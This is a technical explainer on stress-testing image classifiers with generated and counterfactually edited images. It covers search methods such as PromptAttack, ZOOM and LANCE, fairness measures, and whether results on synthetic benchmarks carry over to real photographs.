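Adding the flower made the classifier mistake flies for bees about 500 times as often. Because each rate was estimated from only 20 errors, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 270 to 920. Even with the flower, the classifier mistook fewer than one in a hundred flies for bees.

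Failure rates also depend on the generator. The classifier's overall failure rate on flies was 0.48% on plain generated images but 8% on ImageNet's test photographs, perhaps because Imagen tends to generate typical, easily recognised flies.

### What rare errors cost

If a share p of images leads to a certain error, collecting k such errors takes about k/p images. For 20 flies taken for bees, that is

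- without the flower: 20/0.000014 ≈ 1.4 million images
- with the flower: 20/0.0072 ≈ 2,800 images.

Blind sampling means generating images of a class without specifying anything else, and the classifier gets almost all of these images right. Finding even one fly that the classifier mistakes for a bee takes about 71,000 images on average.

In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) needed about 200 hours on one NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, to obtain 51,600 usable images. At that rate, a search using 1.4 million images would take over seven months, and one using 2,800 would take about 11 hours. Newer chips and generators are faster, but the larger search would still take about 500 times as long.

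Someone who already suspects that flowers cause the error doesn't need to measure the baseline error rate precisely. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 plain images without this error would put the baseline below 0.01%, which is 72 times lower than the rate with flowers. In a follow-up test, Wiles and colleagues similarly stopped after 20,000 images if no error had appeared. This shortcut only works for checking an existing suspicion, because their method has to caption images that produced errors to discover the flower in the first place.

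Blind sampling also misses failures in scenes that the generator rarely produces. For Persian cats, the search found failures with the green background. When Wiles and colleagues tried snow, the classifier mistook the cats for snow leopards five times as often as with the green background, and the overall failure rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. Imagen presumably generated too few cats in snow for the search to find this. It can also generate rare cases too often. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 real crayfish.

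### Searching combinations of attributes

Metzen and colleagues start from a list of attributes, as SWD does for photographs, rather than sampling blindly. Their method, PromptAttack, inserts one value of each attribute into a template sentence. For minivans, the attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Testing them all with 16 images each would take about 300,000 images.

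They reduced this number with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. It chooses a small set of combinations in which every possible trio of values, such as "orange", "rear view" and "snowy", appears at least once. This took 1,230 combinations and 19,680 images.

One of the worst prompts described a small orange minivan, seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. A ViT-B/16, another ImageNet classifier, classified 300 of 1,000 such minivans as snowplows. Changing only one attribute at a time did not cause this error. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and in snow than minivans, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing.

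PromptAttack uses only 16 images per combination, so it can find common errors but not rare ones. If flies on flowers were one of the combinations, the chance that any of the 16 images showed the confusion with bees would be only 11%. PromptAttack also ranks combinations by the median of the classifier's probabilities, which reduces the influence of a few badly drawn images but also of a few genuine errors.

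Le Coz and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to search when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a simple predictive model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next trial, and updates it with the new result. They tested a classifier that distinguishes dogs from everything else and was over 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs. Five attributes (weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint) gave 1,032 combinations after they removed contradictions such as sunshine at night.

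The search begins with ten random combinations. For each combination, the program generates 50 usable images and measures the classifier's accuracy, which takes about 12 minutes. A linear regression then estimates the effect of each attribute value on accuracy. If accuracy is low for blue dogs and for fog, the program will soon test blue dogs in fog.

To judge the search, Le Coz and colleagues first measured accuracy on all 1,032 combinations. Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst tenth after testing about 300 combinations according to one of the paper's graphs, or about 40% of them according to its text. That would take between 60 and 83 hours of computing, compared with 200 for testing every combination. Random selection would have found only 29% to 40% of the worst tenth by then, and combinatorial testing did little better.

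This result depends on how failures arise. The regression adds up a separate effect for each attribute value, which evidently worked well for dogs. It would work badly for the orange minivan, because none of the attributes causes errors alone, so it would predict high accuracy for the combination. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a combination that is difficult for a different reason from the others. A user could split the budget between Bayesian optimisation and combinatorial testing, which tries the trios regardless of earlier results.

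### When the image does not match the prompt

A prompt is a reliable label only if the generator draws what the prompt describes. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen drew the wrong object in 1.45% of images from unambiguous prompts. The classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees half as often, so Imagen might have drawn bees in the images counted as errors.

Comparing classifiers helps to rule this out. If 0.72% of the images really showed bees, a better classifier should also label those images as bees. On images from the same prompt, a ViT-B/8 predicted bees only 0.0027% of the time, so nearly all the errors probably came from the ResNet-50. Similarly, VGG16 classified 25% of the minivan images as snowplows, but the newer ConvNeXt-B classified only 1% of the same images that way.

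Generators are less reliable for unusual scenes. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for descriptions that generators draw wrongly and found over 247,000 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version used for the minivans. It links these failures to a lack of training examples. Generators are therefore more likely to fail on the rare combinations for which testers most need generated images. Newer generators still need checking. *FineGRAIN* (2025) tests five generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, for 27 specific kinds of failure based on user complaints.

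Many teams filter the images automatically. Le Coz and colleagues kept an image only if CLIP matched it to its own prompt rather than to any of the other 1,031. For some prompts, they had to generate hundreds of images to get 50. The filter still let through some bad images, including green dogs on a rainy mountain at night, nearly all of which looked like cartoons. As in a text search, CLIP may also reject images that are hard for the model under test. Having a person check the errors as well is safer, and takes little time if there are only 20.

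### Matching the images to a dataset

Generated images can match the prompt and still differ from the vision model's usual images in ways the prompt doesn't mention. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier's accuracy was only 2%, which suggests that grass severely impairs the classifier.

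Accuracy was low because the generated plates were empty. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion nearly always drew them empty. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates that resembled ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass in the image and 75% with it, compared with 6% on empty plates.

To match ImageNet, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion to create an invented word for each of the dataset's 1,000 classes. A text-to-image model represents each word in a prompt as a list of numbers. Textual Inversion adds a new word and adjusts only that word's numbers until prompts containing it lead the model to reproduce a given set of images. A user can then put the invented word for plates into an ordinary sentence, such as "a photo of a ... in the grass".

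They also used CLIP to filter the images, checking separately for the object and the requested change. About 93% of the images without a change passed, compared with 80% of those in grass and 60% of those in water. The threshold for the object would reject a fifth of ImageNet's validation photographs, so the filter probably removes some unusual but correct images.

Matching lets testers attribute a drop in accuracy to the grass, but it also preserves patterns in the dataset, such as food on the plates. The classifier did fail on empty plates, but only the unmatched images happened to reveal this. It is therefore worth running both kinds of prompt and, when accuracy differs sharply, checking what else changed. Methods that edit real photographs, such as LANCE, reduce the mismatch by starting from the dataset's own images.

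### Why ImageNet-D scores are so low

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a fixed test set from generated images. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images pairing each of 113 kinds of object with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP recognised the object in about 94% to 96% of these images, so most were easy.

They then kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. After people removed bad images, 4,835 remained. A ResNet-101 was right 12.6% of the time on this set, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet.

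As with images from an AdaVision session, that score does not estimate how often the model fails on unusual backgrounds or materials. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 images, 200 of which all four models misclassify. A fifth model misclassifies 500 images in the pool, including 160 of those 200. Its accuracy is 95% on the whole pool but 20% on the 200 images kept after selection.

A comparison by Zhang, Pan and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. They selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, keeping only those on which all the selecting models failed. Another version of CLIP scored 68.0% on all the photographs, 11.1% on the selected ones and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. Selection alone can therefore produce a drop in accuracy as large as the one on ImageNet-D.

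Even comparisons between models need care. The selection probably disadvantages models that resemble the four used to choose the images. Models that answer in text had an easier task, since they only had to choose between the correct object and one wrong one. LLaVA, one of these models, scored 49.7%, which is no better than the 50% expected from random guessing, although it looks far better than the ResNet-101's 12.6%.

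ImageNet-D is still useful for finding hypotheses about model failures. For example, CLIP mistook a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks in one image, and a tester could check whether it makes the same mistake on new images of benches in pools.

### Optimised images and language-model agents

Work from 2025 uses feedback from the model under test to steer the search more directly. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, look for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. For leopards, their program adjusts the input to an image generator to minimise

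−log P(model answers "yes" to "leopard") − log(1 − P(detector finds a leopard)).

The first term rewards images in which the model under test predicts a leopard. The second penalises images in which a separate object detector detects one, because otherwise the program could succeed by drawing a leopard.

The program uses the generated image only as a search query. CLIP retrieves similar real photographs from a collection of billions, and the program keeps those that the model misclassifies and in which the detector finds no leopard. It then searches for photographs similar to each of these to check that the model misclassifies them too. One group it found for leopards was pictures of beads.

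For PaliGemma, one of three models tested, this method found 3,895 groups of misleading photographs across 380 kinds of object, compared with 1,892 using text queries from a language model. The photographs found using optimised images also had less in common with the language model's suggestions. However, the method needs the tested model's gradients and relies on the detector instead of human labels.

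Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use a language model to run the whole search. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can query the model under test, generate and edit images, and write programs that combine these steps. It proposes an attribute that might affect the tested model's score for an object, such as a classroom for "teacher", and tests the idea with experiments.

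When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for images with and without the attribute, and the generator FLUX.1-dev creates the images. If the scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts another round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each built to give a lower score when a certain attribute was missing. They asked GPT-4 whether SAIA's description or one from a simpler method was closer to the truth. For the models that depended most strongly on their attribute, GPT-4 chose SAIA's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Ten further models each depended on two attributes. SAIA found both in four of the five models that required both at once, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped searching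 once it had found the first.

SAIA also found that YOLOv8, an object detector tested on driving scenes, gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk. This pattern is worth investigating but is not yet a failure mode, because a lower score does not always mean a missed pedestrian.

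## Changing one attribute of an image at a time

Images generated from text can show that a model errs more often on one kind of picture than on another, but the two kinds may differ in several ways. When Wiles and colleagues added a flower to the prompt, the generator also drew different flies, which may have been smaller or seen from another angle. A counterfactual image is an edited copy of an image with one attribute changed, for which the correct answer should stay the same. If nothing else differs and the model's prediction changes, the edited attribute caused the change.

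Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates the reason for changing one attribute at a time with a study of hiring. Faculty members judged résumés for a lab manager post that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and were significantly more likely to favour John. Only the name could explain the difference. Changing someone's apparent age in a photograph without altering anything else is much harder than swapping a name on a résumé.

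### How ZOOM finds an edit that changes the answer

Zero-shot Model Diagnosis (ZOOM), a method by Luo and colleagues, edits images generated by StyleGAN, which turns a list of numbers called the style vector into an image. The researchers used one StyleGAN trained on human faces and another trained on animal faces. The user supplies a list of attributes, such as "eyeglasses" or "bangs" (hair over the forehead).

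ZOOM first turns each phrase into an edit direction. It subtracts CLIP's embedding of a neutral phrase from its embedding of the phrase with the attribute:

Δt = CLIP("a face with eyeglasses") − CLIP("a face").

ZOOM uses a table M to translate this difference into a change of the style vector. M is built by changing one style number at a time and recording how CLIP's embedding of the image changes. Multiplying M by Δt gives a value for each style number. ZOOM sets values below a threshold to zero, so style numbers with little connection to eyeglasses stay fixed. The result is the edit direction Δs.

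An edited image comes from the style vector

s + Σᵢ wᵢ Δsᵢ/‖Δsᵢ‖,

where s is the original vector and wᵢ is the strength of attribute i. Dividing by the length ‖Δsᵢ‖ puts all attributes on the same scale. A negative wᵢ moves the image away from the attribute.

The program then looks for the strengths that minimise

L = α L_target + β L_struct + γ L_attr.

- L_target is small when the model under test gives the edited image the opposite answer from the original.
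- L_struct is small when the two images have similar contrast, background and shapes.
- L_attr is small when CLIP sees no change in the property that the model is supposed to recognise. Without it, the search could fool an eyeglasses classifier by simply removing the glasses.

The numbers α, β and γ set the weight of each term. At every step, the program computes the gradient ∇L, which shows how the loss changes with each strength, and updates

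w ← clamp(w − η∇L, −ε, ε).

Here η is the step size, and the clamp keeps every strength between −ε and ε because exaggerated edits ruin the image. With ε = 30, a step that would raise a strength from 29.9 to 30.4 stops at 30. Each change here affects a named attribute, whereas attacks on individual pixels, which also follow gradients, make changes that rarely mean anything to a person.

### The sensitivity score

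To compare attributes, ZOOM runs the search along one attribute at a time and averages the change in the model's predicted probability:

hᵢ = average of |f(x) − f(x̂ᵢ)|.

In this formula, f(x) is the probability for the original image and f(x̂ᵢ) is the probability after the most damaging edit of attribute i. Suppose an age classifier gives three faces probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10 of being young, and the search along "bangs" changes these to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40. The score is the average size of the changes (0.50, 0.10 and 0.30), which is 0.30. Only the first face crosses 0.5 and gets a different answer. The score also doesn't show the direction of the changes, since the probability of being young fell for two faces and rose for one.

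Because the search picks the strength that misleads the model most, the score is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary bangs. A longer search also finds more failures. ZOOM changed an age classifier's answer on 62% of images with five attributes, and on 93% with three more attributes and more search steps. These figures don't estimate how often the classifier errs in use.

To test the method, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on 10,000 young faces with bangs, 10,000 older faces without them and only 100 faces of each other combination. ZOOM correctly gave "bangs" the highest score. With a different editor, trained with labels for 15 attributes, bangs also ranked first, but the classifier appeared less sensitive to the other attributes. Some of ZOOM's scores for those attributes may therefore come from edits that changed more than one thing.

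A high sensitivity score does not always mean that the model has a fault. ZOOM found that a cat-or-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are reasonable evidence of a cat. In a study with 34 participants, participants agreed that the edits had not changed the correct answer for 91% to 94% of human faces and 88% to 90% of animal faces, so a changed prediction may be correct for the rest.

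Retraining on edited images can greatly reduce a classifier's sensitivity to the edits without improving its accuracy on ordinary photographs much. After Luo and colleagues retrained the age classifier this way, its prediction stayed the same for 96% of new edited images, up from 9%. Its accuracy on CelebA photographs rose only from 86.1% to 86.3%.

ZOOM needs gradients, a list of attributes and a generator for the right kind of image. Luo and colleagues report that their generator struggles with images unlike its training data. They also assume that CLIP is unbiased, although it influences both the edits and the check that the correct answer has not changed.

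### Searching without a list of attributes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, try to remove the need for a list of attributes. Their method, UMO, learns the edit first and names it afterwards. It starts from random changes to the style vector and adjusts them until the same edit misleads the model on many images. The loss resembles ZOOM's, with an added penalty on the size of the edit. To find several weaknesses, UMO learns several edits at once and, for each image, updates only the one that misleads the model most.

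To name an edit, the program subtracts CLIP's embedding of each original image from that of the edited version. It does the same with pairs of phrases, such as "an image of a face" and "an image of a face, lipstick", and picks the attribute whose text difference best matches the image difference. After each choice it lowers the scores of attributes with similar meanings, because otherwise it would pick "full lips" and "lip gloss" as well as "lipstick".

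UMO needs the term that keeps the correct answer fixed. When Wang and colleagues removed it while testing a classifier of perceived gender, the edit changed the person's perceived gender. With all terms in place, UMO ranked the planted attribute first for two of three biased classifiers, one that relied on smiles and one that relied on lipstick. For the third, an age classifier biased towards bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second. Wang and colleagues consider brown hair a real bias, since 86% of brown-haired people in CelebA have the label "young". However, most people in CelebA have that label, so the figure overstates the connection.

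UMO still relies on a list of candidate names, which GPT-4 writes. But it edits the images before naming the attribute, so a weakness missing from the list can still show up in the images, where a person may notice it. UMO also needs gradients and a generator for the domain. Wang and colleagues found that two different generators led to the same six top attributes, out of 88 candidates, for a cat-or-dog classifier. CLIP chose the names in both cases, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the choice of generator matters little than that the names are correct.

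### LANCE edits ordinary photographs

LANCE, by Prabhu and colleagues, edits labelled photographs of any scene in five steps.

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of image, such as photograph or painting.
3. A text filter drops edits too close in meaning to the correct answer, which might change it, and edits that hardly change the caption.
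4. Stable Diffusion regenerates the photograph with the new caption. It starts from noise that reproduces the original and reuses the original's attention maps, which link words to parts of the image, so most of the scene should stay in place.
5. CLIP checks that the image changed in the same way as the caption and now fits the new caption better than the old one.

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognise by their surroundings. In one case, changing huskies to schnauzers made a ResNet-50 miss a dog sled, perhaps because schnauzers rarely pull sleds in its training images. Background changes had the largest effect overall.

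Regenerating a photograph could itself cause errors, so they also regenerated every photograph with its original caption. As a second comparison, they replaced a random word in each caption. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

| Model | Original | Regenerated, no edit | Random word replaced | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
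| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Regeneration alone hardly affected accuracy, but this control does not cover damage from the editing step. LANCE's edited images had an FID, which measures how far a set of images is statistically from the originals, of 55.4, compared with 13.6 for unedited regenerations. Random edits had a similar FID, 51.6, so they are a better control for image quality. They lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.1 points, which suggests that its drop with LANCE came mainly from the content of the edits. For CLIP, random edits account for 6.1 of the 8.0 points lost with LANCE.

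Some edits may also have changed the correct answer. Prabhu and colleagues describe one for the class "space bar", in which a stapler replaced the typewriter. Fifteen people checked 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, a model that was right on 80% of the originals loses up to 4 points of accuracy (0.05 × 80%) for answers that are not mistakes, compared with ResNet-50's total drop of 5.8 points.

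### Editing perceived gender to test commercial classifiers

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, applied the same idea to fairness. They used counterfactual fairness, a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A classifier satisfies it if changing a sensitive attribute A, such as gender, leaves the probability of every answer y the same:

P(Y_{A←a}(x) = y | x) = P(Y_{A←a′}(x) = y | x).

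The arrow means that someone has set the attribute to the value a or a′ by editing image x.

Joo and Kärkkäinen built their editor from two networks. An encoder compresses a face into numbers and is trained against a third network so that this network can't predict the person's gender from them. A decoder rebuilds the face from those numbers and a separate value, a, which runs from −2 (very feminine) to 2 (very masculine). They also held attributes such as smiling and age fixed and pasted back only the facial skin, so hair, clothes and background stayed the same.

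They collected photographs for 129 occupations, made seven versions of each with evenly spaced values of a, and sent these to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they counted how many photographs received it at each value of a and divided that number by the count for the neutral face (a = 0). They then fitted a straight line to these ratios, the slope of which measures sensitivity.

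Google's slope for "secretary" was −0.14, meaning that each step of 1 towards a more masculine face lowered the number of photographs with that label by about 14% of its neutral level. Its slope for "nurse" was −0.07. IBM's slope for "scientist" was +0.25, and Clarifai's slopes were −0.27 for "receptionist" and +0.34 for "film director". Edits of perceived race changed the services' labels less. The results describe the services around 2020, but anyone can repeat the method on a current service because it needs only the service's outputs.

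The slopes are relative, so a rare label can have a steep slope while affecting few people. The slopes also don't measure errors, because Joo and Kärkkäinen did not check whether "scientist" was the right label for each photograph. The edits never changed the hair, so some put a feminine face under a typically masculine haircut, and the classifiers may have reacted partly to that unusual combination.

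### Why passing an edit test does not make error rates equal

An edit test compares a model's outputs on two versions of an image of the same person, while a fairness gap is the difference in the model's errors between groups of real people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a blond-hair classifier ignores every facial sign of sex but relies on hair length. It recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair. Editing the jaw or adding a beard never changes its answer, so it passes the edit test. But if 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it recognises 80% of the women and 45% of the men, a gap of 35 points.

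Conversely, if making a face more masculine always lowers the probability of "blond" from 0.95 to 0.75, the sensitivity score is 0.20, but the classifier still predicts "blond" and nobody is misclassified.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the first pattern in trained models. They edited the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs and measured how often a blond-hair classifier changed its answer. They also edited hair length alone. On the original photographs, they measured the group gap, the largest difference in how often men and women with the same true hair colour get a given answer.

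| Training method | Answer changes when sex is edited | Group gap | Answer changes when hair length is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Matching each photograph to its edited version | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Matching both versions to an ordinary model's average output | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

Training a model to treat both versions alike cut the changed answers by three quarters, but the group gap grew slightly. Jung and colleagues explain this with hair length, which is correlated with the facial signs of sex but not caused by them. A model that can no longer use those signs may rely on hair length instead, and the last column supports this. They also prove that if a model passes the edit test perfectly, the gap cannot exceed the largest effect of such a correlated attribute on the model's answers, averaged over people with the same correct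 answer. In the example above, that limit is 90% − 40% = 50 points.

The third method reduced both measures, but its accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than with ordinary training. The 2.5% result for the second method may also overstate its benefit, because the same editor produced both its training pairs and the test pairs. The model could have learned to ignore the traces that editor typically leaves.

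### When one edit changes several things

A prediction can also change because the editor altered something the user didn't ask it to. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in one caption, the editor also changed the person's perceived gender and made the body more muscular. If a classifier then fails, the cause could be the new role, the gender or the build. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed perceived race. Prabhu and colleagues checked all 781 edited images and removed eight more with similar problems.

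*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation for why one type of editor changes several attributes at once. In CelebA, blond hair often occurs with makeup and the label "female", so the direction that most quickly changes a blond-hair classifier's output combines all three. An edit along that direction changes hair colour, makeup and perceived gender together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor that removed makeup when used to produce a male face but kept long hair, because CelebA also contains men with long hair.

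Newer editors still have this problem. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three recent editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender. According to two AI models that rated the results, 62% to 71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. In a separate test of occupations, two of the editors shifted people towards the stereotypical gender 84% and 86% of the time. Human raters confirmed that skin lightening differed by race but reported less of it overall than the AI models did, so the true shares are probably lower.

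Adding a description of the person's appearance to the instruction reduced the change in perceived race. The reduction was largest for Black people, at 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The description also made the editor less likely to carry out the requested change, lowering its score for doing so by 0.43 points.

In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) counted unrequested changes in about a million images from six editing models. For example, asking for a bob cut often also turned the hair brown. The models made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, though Flux-Dev raised the average by making more than 60. The best model made about 14 per 100 on CelebA. Unrequested changes were more common for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for older people.

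Such differences can make a model appear to have a fairness gap when it does not. Suppose unrequested changes alter a model's answer half the time, regardless of who is in the image. If the editor makes such changes to 10% of images of light-skinned men and 30% of images of dark-skinned men, the model's answer changes for 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. The model then appears less stable for dark-skinned men, although the editor caused the whole difference.

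### How to check an edit

The most direct way to check an edit is to list everything that changed. Nair and colleagues had a language model describe eight features of each face, such as hair colour, beard and glasses, before and after editing. They then tabulated the requested changes against the actual ones. If requests for red hair often add stubble, for example, a result attributed to red hair may be due to stubble. The model's descriptions matched human ones only about 80% of the time, so some of the recorded changes never happened. Nair and colleagues also left out makeup and facial expressions, which they considered too hard to judge. Luo and colleagues used CLIP to run a similar check on ZOOM and found that the intended attribute usually changed most. However, the edits also relied on CLIP, so the check could contain the same errors.

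A tester can also edit only the suspected side effect, as Jung and colleagues did with hair length. In the lifeguard case, this would mean changing only the person's perceived gender and checking whether the classifier still fails. If it does, the result provides little evidence about lifeguards. Restricting the edit to one region, as in *Gender Slopes*, prevents changes elsewhere in the image but not side effects within the region.

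Some newer editors try to separate the attributes from the start. DiDAE, by Bender and colleagues, represents an image's embedding as a sum of many directions, changes the amount of one direction within the range found in real images, and generates an image from the result. When searching for features that a classifier relies on, it counts an edit only if the classifier's prediction changes and the image has changed along the intended direction. Other attributes may still change, so someone has to check the images. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, the automatic name for one influential direction was "tracks", but the edited images showed that it meant a central view down a receding track, not rails in general.

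*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) corrects for a correlated attribute that the user names. On CelebA, its method generated faces of one sex with the same mix of hair colours as the whole population.

Human review catches more, but it is labour-intensive. Jung and colleagues had five people judge each of 720 edited CelebA pairs and kept the 230 that at least three accepted, or about 16 judgements per usable pair. Five other people then found that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the kept pairs and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0%.

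Even these pairs involve a choice about what counts as part of the edit. The editor tended to remove makeup when it made women look like men, and Jung and colleagues decided not to reject pairs for that reason alone. Some changed answers in their test may therefore be due to makeup. Separating the effects of makeup and apparent gender requires deciding before editing whether makeup may change, then rejecting the pairs that break that rule.

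## Checking whether results on generated images hold for real ones

A test on generated or edited images can support three different claims about photographs:

- The error rate carries over, so the model errs about as often on real images of the same kind.
- The ranking carries over, so the model that does best on generated images also does best on real ones.
- The failure mode carries over. If the model finds generated stop signs harder with snow than without it, the same is true of photographs.

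Tests on generated images can give the right ranking of models but the wrong error rates or failure modes. Suppose one model errs on 10% of photographs and 20% of generated images, and a second errs on 15% and 30%. The first model is better on both sets, but both models' error rates are twice as high on generated images. If the generator also smears the lettering on signs whenever it draws snow, both models may appear to have trouble with snowy signs even if neither does in photographs.

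Checking an error rate requires a random sample of labelled photographs from the conditions in which the model will be used. This sample gives the rate directly, so the generated images aren't needed to estimate it. Checking a ranking requires scores for several models on both generated and real images. Checking a failure mode requires only one model, but the photographs must include both the slice where the model is thought to fail and comparable images outside it.

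Error rates on generated images can be higher or lower than on real ones. The classifier that Wiles and colleagues tested failed far less often on generated flies than on photographed ones. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, asked models which objects two pictures had in common. The models generally did worse on scenes from a game engine than on photographs, and the size of the gap varied by model. No single correction factor can therefore convert a synthetic error rate into a real one.

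### Two tests of drone detectors

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, examined whether generated images lead to the same choice of model as real drone images. Their first case was finding debris on roads. They used the image generator Nano Banana Pro to add debris to frames from drone videos. A model screened out images with obvious faults, and a person reviewed each remaining image. One annotator then drew boxes around the debris and another checked them. This produced 200 images, which they compared with 76 real ones.

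The second case used eight classes of road user, such as pedestrians, cars and vans. The real images were 1,610 test photographs from VisDrone, a public drone dataset. The 446 generated images came from a different generator and showed five kinds of scene, including fires, illegal parking and water rescues.

| Case and measure | Model | Real | Generated | Rank on real images | Rank on generated images |
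|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris, F1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 2 | 2 |
| | LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 3 | 3 |
| | Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 4 | 4 |
| Road users, average precision (0–100) | Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| | RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| | YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| | YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

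For road debris, all four models scored lower on generated images than on real ones, but their ranking stayed the same. Zhi and colleagues resampled each set of images 10,000 times to see how much of this could be luck. Gemini came first every time on both sets, but the order of the other three models remained uncertain. In random subsets of 76 generated images, the full ranking matched the one on real images only 71% of the time. The test therefore supports choosing Gemini but gives little evidence about which model is second. Gemini led by 0.2 on the real images, and a lead that large is more likely to hold on generated images than a narrow one.

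The models' errors changed more between real and generated images than their ranking did. Rex-Omni made 1.91 false detections per real image and 10.24 per generated image, while its number of correct detections per image hardly changed. About 54% of its detections were correct on real images and 19% on generated ones. Someone who saw only the generated results would greatly overestimate how many false detections it makes on real images.

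In the second case, every score rose and the preferred detector changed from Faster R-CNN to RF-DETR. Spearman's rank correlation summarises such changes:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Here the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

The scores on real images span only 2.2 points, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for this case, so chance may partly explain the models' order on those images. Chance is less likely to explain why Faster R-CNN trailed RF-DETR by 12.75 points on the generated images. However, the generated images also showed different scenes than those in VisDrone. Real photographs of fires and water rescues might have changed the ranking too, so the result does not prove that image generation caused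 the change.

In a separate comparison, the generated images differed greatly in content from 194 real photographs of the same five kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the generated ones. Small targets were also scarce in the generated images. Zhi and colleagues called a box small if its share of the image was below the first quartile for real images of that scene, so about 25% of real boxes count as small. Among generated boxes, 0.78% were small for illegal fishing, 1.05% for illegal parking and 0.35% for water rescue.

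A shortage of small targets can hide a detector's serious weakness on them. A detector that misses 60% of small targets and 10% of the others misses 22.5% of all targets if a quarter are small, but only 10.5% if 1% are small. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that target size caused the change in ranking, since they did not vary size separately.

### How closely real test sets agree with each other

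Real test sets also differ in which model they rank best, so it is unreasonable to expect a generated set to match any one of them perfectly. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used these differences as a baseline for evaluating synthetic datasets. They ran 24 face recognition models, which judge whether two images show the same person, on 12 synthetic and 7 real datasets.

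The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real sets. On the strictest measure, the share of genuine pairs a model rejects when the threshold allows no false matches, MorphFace's average correlation with the real sets was 0.79, while the real sets' average correlations with one another ranged from 0.58 to 0.78. On this measure, MorphFace ranks models about as well as another real dataset would.

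The scores themselves carried over less well. Accuracy on MorphFace differed from accuracy on the real sets by 3 percentage points on average, enough to make a 2% error rate look like 5%. On the strictest measure, the average difference was 24 points.

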